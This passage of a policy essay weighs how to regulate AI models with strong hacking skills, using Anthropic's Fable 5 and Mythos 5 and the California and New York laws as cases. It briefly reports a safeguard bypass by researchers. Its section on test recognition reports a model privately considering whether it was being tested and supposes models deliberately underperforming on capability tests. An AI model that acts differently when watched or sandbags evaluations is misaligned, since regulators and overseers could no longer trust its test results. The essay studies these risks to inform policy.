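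Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) plays down the incident. The company found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the government restricted Fable for a capability that other models on the market also had. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it published which models it had tested, so rivals could check the result.

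Fortune (2026) reported that on 26 June the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, without mentioning any change for Fable 5. The product with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. That order makes much more sense if officials cared about who the customers were than if they were judging the products by ability. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' method more than 99% of the time. Poireault (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the classifier also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

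Officials restricted Anthropic's models and also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

Anthropic released its latest pair of models on 9 November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model at the same price. Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through verification programmes, which Anthropic had recently expanded.

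### Sorting the pair by six criteria

Suppose a legislature wants developers to vet customers before selling them any model that would greatly help someone break into computers. Its drafters have to define which models the rule covers.

A rule covering models designed primarily for break-ins would cover neither product. Anthropic describes both as "designed to tackle the most daunting technical challenges", which doesn't specify a field. A clause like the one in the laser protocol, covering any model that has break-ins as one of its functions, might cover Mythos, because Anthropic lifts the safeguards so that security teams can do this kind of work. But those teams have the computer owners' permission, so even that clause might not apply if it referred to the crime of breaking in rather than the technique.

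The reach of a rule based on declared purpose depends on which purposes it lists. A rule that lists attacks would cover neither Mythos nor Fable, because no supplier declares that its product is for crime. A rule that lists security testing would cover Mythos but not Fable. This is backwards in one respect, because Anthropic already vets Mythos customers, while Fable has far more users and only its safeguards keep the same hacking skill from them. The rule would not require those safeguards.

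The user's purpose is the best criterion for telling a defender from a criminal, and Anthropic relies on it heavily. Anthropic divides cyber requests into four categories. It prohibits some outright, such as building ransomware, because they help attackers far more than defenders. It classes penetration testing and writing exploits as "high-risk dual use", where the difference between good and bad lies in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". Fable's classifiers are meant to block this work too, until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts. They are meant to allow many lower-risk tasks, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find, and nearly all ordinary defensive work.

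A rule that requires developers to vet customers can't be limited to those with criminal aims, because vetting is how a developer would identify them. Rules based on the user's purpose work better as criminal law, which applies after someone has acted.

Defining the technology by capability seems more promising, but what the rule covers depends on whether testers switch off the safeguards. If they do, the rule covers both Mythos and Fable, because the two products share one model. If they test each product as customers receive it, Mythos is covered and Fable may not be. Testing without safeguards shows what a thief would get by stealing the model, so a rule on physical security should use that method. A rule on vetting customers has more reason to test the products as supplied, since that shows what a customer can do with them, though the result can change whenever the developer adjusts a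 classifier.

A compute threshold treats both products alike because they come from the same training. Whether it covers them depends only on where the threshold is set, not on their hacking ability. A threshold that covered them would also cover an equally large model that was bad at finding flaws, though such a model might be hard to build.

Finally, the drafters could cover capable models that lack adequate safeguards, much as the EU does for systems that can produce fake nudes. Fable would not be covered if its classifiers are good enough. Mythos would be covered if only refusals and filters count as safeguards, but not if checks on customers count too. This is close to what the legislature wanted, because a developer could either block the dangerous work or find out who was asking for it. But it is hard to judge whether safeguards are adequate. In June, Anthropic and the US government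 disagreed sharply about how much the same bypass mattered.

| Criterion | What it covers | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Design purpose | Neither | Anthropic built one model for many tasks |
| Declared purpose | Neither, or Mythos alone | Nobody declares an attack as the purpose, but Anthropic offers Mythos for security work |
| User's purpose | Neither in itself | The result depends on the customer, whichever product they use |
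| Capability without safeguards | Both | The underlying model is the same |
| Capability as sold | Mythos, and Fable if its safeguards fail | Classifiers block hacking tasks in Fable |
| Compute | Both or neither | The products share one training history |
| Safeguards | Mythos, unless vetting counts | Anthropic replaces some filters with checks on customers |

Protocol III's wording would exempt both products, though perhaps for different reasons. Fable's hacking skill is like the burning caused by a smoke shell, which counts as "incidental" however severe it is, so the 181 Firefox exploits would make no difference. Mythos is nearer to an armour-piercing incendiary round, because Anthropic deliberately leaves the skill available to some customers as one function among many. Protocol III would exempt such an "additional" effect only if the weapon's designers meant it for acceptable targets.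 By analogy, Mythos would be exempt only if Anthropic means the skill for defence, and the verification programme is good evidence that it does. The wording would also exempt the preview that Anthropic thought too dangerous to release.

### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

Leading developers have written capability thresholds into their safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, rates a model "High" in cybersecurity if it could automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI promises safeguards before it releases such a model. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has similar levels. Neither policy takes into account what the developer built the model for.

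Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview seems to have been less formal. Anthropic noted in its 2025 system cards that its policy set no formal threshold for cyber skills. The two thresholds it revised in its *Risk Report* (2026) concern the automation of AI research and the development of new biological and chemical weapons. Its staff therefore probably relied on their own judgement, and could have decided otherwise without breaking a written rule. This is the best-known case of a company restricting a model for its hacking skill.

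Applying formal thresholds also requires judgement. Anthropic's biology evidence for Mythos 5.2 included an exercise in which teams used the model to plan research on bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed its second biology threshold.

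Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with that conclusion but complains that Anthropic has not explained "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". He thinks the company gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel, and that it usually decides well. He disagrees with its decision on the threshold for automated AI research, citing an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9. A company can use a threshold of this kind for its own decisions, but it would make a poor law because a regulator could not show that a developer who disagreed was wrong.

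Test results soon go out of date because skills can jump from one model to the next. A month before the Mythos announcement, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Tests also become too easy. Mythos Preview did so well on the existing ones that Anthropic began testing it on undiscovered flaws in real software, which gives impressive results but no fixed scale for setting a legal limit.

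Some limits also depend on what competing models can do. Anthropic tries to stop Fable from finding software flaws that other widely available models cannot find. As those models improve, fewer flaws fall under the limit, even though each one is as useful to an attacker as before. This approach is reasonable for a company, because blocking a skill that all its competitors offer mainly inconveniences its own customers. If a legislature wrote a rule this way, the rule would stop covering a dangerous skill once enough companies offered it.

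Safeguards can also distort test results. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) notes that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a general test of computer work, although the two share the same model. The classifiers had intervened on tasks unrelated to hacking. Fable's score therefore understates the underlying model's ability.

### When a model recognises the test

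A model that can tell when it is being tested might behave differently in tests than in real work. In about 29% of the transcripts from one set of behavioural tests, Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested, according to *Overview*, a third-party summary of the model's system card. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5, a later and smaller model, put this awareness into words significantly more often than earlier models did. The limitations listed in the company's August risk report include the possibility that such awareness is more widespread than the company believes.

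Those findings come mainly from tests of how a model behaves, such as whether it deceives people or ignores instructions. They matter somewhat less for tests of ability, because a model can act honest just for the test but can't fake a working exploit. If Mythos gains control of a program during a test, it has the skill to do so, whether or not it detected that it was being tested.

A model might fail a hacking test because it lacks the skill, because the testers prompted it poorly, or because it detected the test and performed below its ability. A good result can therefore show that a model is above a capability threshold, but a poor result is much weaker evidence that it is below. This is a problem for a rule based on capability, because a developer that wants to avoid the rule needs only a poor result. Regulators could reduce the problem, but not eliminate it, by letting outside testers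 remove a model's safeguards and train it further, as some government institutes already do, and by requiring new tests after each major change.

### California's and New York's triggers

California and New York do not test a model before deciding whether their laws apply. California's SB 53 covers developers of frontier models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. These developers must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

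Developers have heavier duties if they and their affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains the thresholds they use to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, so a company that ignores one of its own thresholds may break the law. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. Lawmakers used compute and revenue to decide which developers have duties, and left those developers to set the capability thresholds.

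New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would have applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computation for their models. Amendments brought it close to California's law, with the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. New York will be stricter than California about incidents, which large developers must report within 72 hours, and can seek penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

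A large developer such as Anthropic can't avoid either law by saying it designed its model for office work or by selling the model under two names. Purpose matters only in California's "generality of output" requirement, which, like the European Parliament's 2023 definition, covers models that have no particular purpose.

Neither law, though, would have stopped Anthropic from selling Mythos Preview to everyone, provided that it published the required documents and followed its own framework. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also includes expert help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it includes cyberattacks only where the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A criminal who carefully directed Mythos through an attack on a power grid would be supervising it, so the attack seems to fall outside the definition, even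 if it did a billion dollars of damage.

The compute trigger also leaves out some useful models. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was one of the models that could identify the flaws in the Amazon report. The original Kimi K2 of 2025 used 32 billion parameters at a time and was trained on about 15.5 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, its training took about 3 × 10^24 operations, roughly 3% of the Californian threshold. Even if training K2.7 took ten times as many, the law would not cover it.

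### Regulating uses

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for looking beyond the model in a 2024 essay, *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*. Their main example is a phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a malicious link or attachment. The text may be ordinary, and the harm lies in the link and the sender's plans, neither of which is available to the model writing the text. The model will therefore sometimes help a criminal unless it refuses to write any persuasive email, which would make it useless for honest business. They conclude that most defences belong elsewhere, such as in email filters, where more information about the context is available.

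Fable and Mythos support the essay's central claim. The same trained model is fit for the public in one setting and restricted to vetted organisations in another, so its safety can't be a property of the model alone. Anthropic's test for high-risk cyber work depends on facts about the user. A rule on uses would also let a hospital check its network with Mythos, while punishing a gang that attacked the network with Fable or any other tool.

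The argument does not establish that developers should be free of duties. The classifiers and customer checks are outside the model, but Anthropic runs them, and nobody downstream could have run them in its place. Punishing misuse is also slow when attackers are anonymous or live in a country that protects them. A rule that covered only use would have given the state no basis to require anything of Anthropic in April 2026, when no customer had yet done anything wrong.

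### Regulating capable models

Supporters of rules on models begin their argument with that moment before release. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, gives three reasons why the most capable models need their own rules: dangerous skills can appear unexpectedly, developers find it hard to keep a released model from causing harm, and models can spread quickly to people who will misuse them.

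Mythos Preview fits the first reason almost exactly, with its leap from two Firefox exploits to 181. The Amazon episode is a mild example of the second. The third reason is the strongest, and it challenges the claim that safety lies outside the model. If someone stole the files that make up Mythos, they would have its hacking skill without the classifiers and customer checks, which would stay with Anthropic. The risk from theft, and from models that anyone can download, therefore depends on what the model can do.

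This case depends on finding the right models without burdening everyone else. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators should use training compute only as a first filter to select models for closer examination, then use tests to choose the precautions each one needs. A compute threshold used this way has to catch dangerous models, but it doesn't have to measure how dangerous they are. Kimi K2's estimated training compute suggests that a threshold of 10^26 may already be too high to catch models with more routine hacking skills. A lower threshold would include more harmless models, but that might be acceptable if they only had to be tested.

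### Regulating large developers

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, proposed a third approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They would apply the main rules to companies selected by a measure such as yearly spending on AI research and development, with $1 billion as a possible threshold. They argued that training compute is becoming a less reliable sign of what a model can do, since developers now get large gains from other techniques, including letting a model work for longer on each problem. They also argued that many of the risks arise from what a company does as a whole, such as how it protects its models from theft and how it uses them internally before the public knows about them.

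Regulating developers instead of models suits a company like Anthropic. Between April and November 2026 it released Mythos Preview and then versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of the pair. A rule on models would have required someone to classify each of them, and perhaps each configuration. A rule on developers would have covered Anthropic throughout, including the weeks when its staff were testing Mythos Preview before the announcement. University groups and start-ups would have known that they were not covered. Financial regulators similarly supervise a large bank without waiting to see which of its loans goes wrong.

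Company size is also only a proxy for danger. A retailer with enormous revenue may train nothing dangerous, which is why SB 53 imposes its heavier duties only on large companies with large models. Missing a small company that sells a dangerous model is a more serious error. A company with 30 staff could download a capable open model, train away its refusals and sell the result to anyone who paid. It would be far too small for Ball and Ramakrishnan's rule and might fall below a compute threshold. If it advertised the product as a general assistant, it would probably avoid a restriction based on design purpose too. The law would have to cover it based on how customers used the model or what the model could do.
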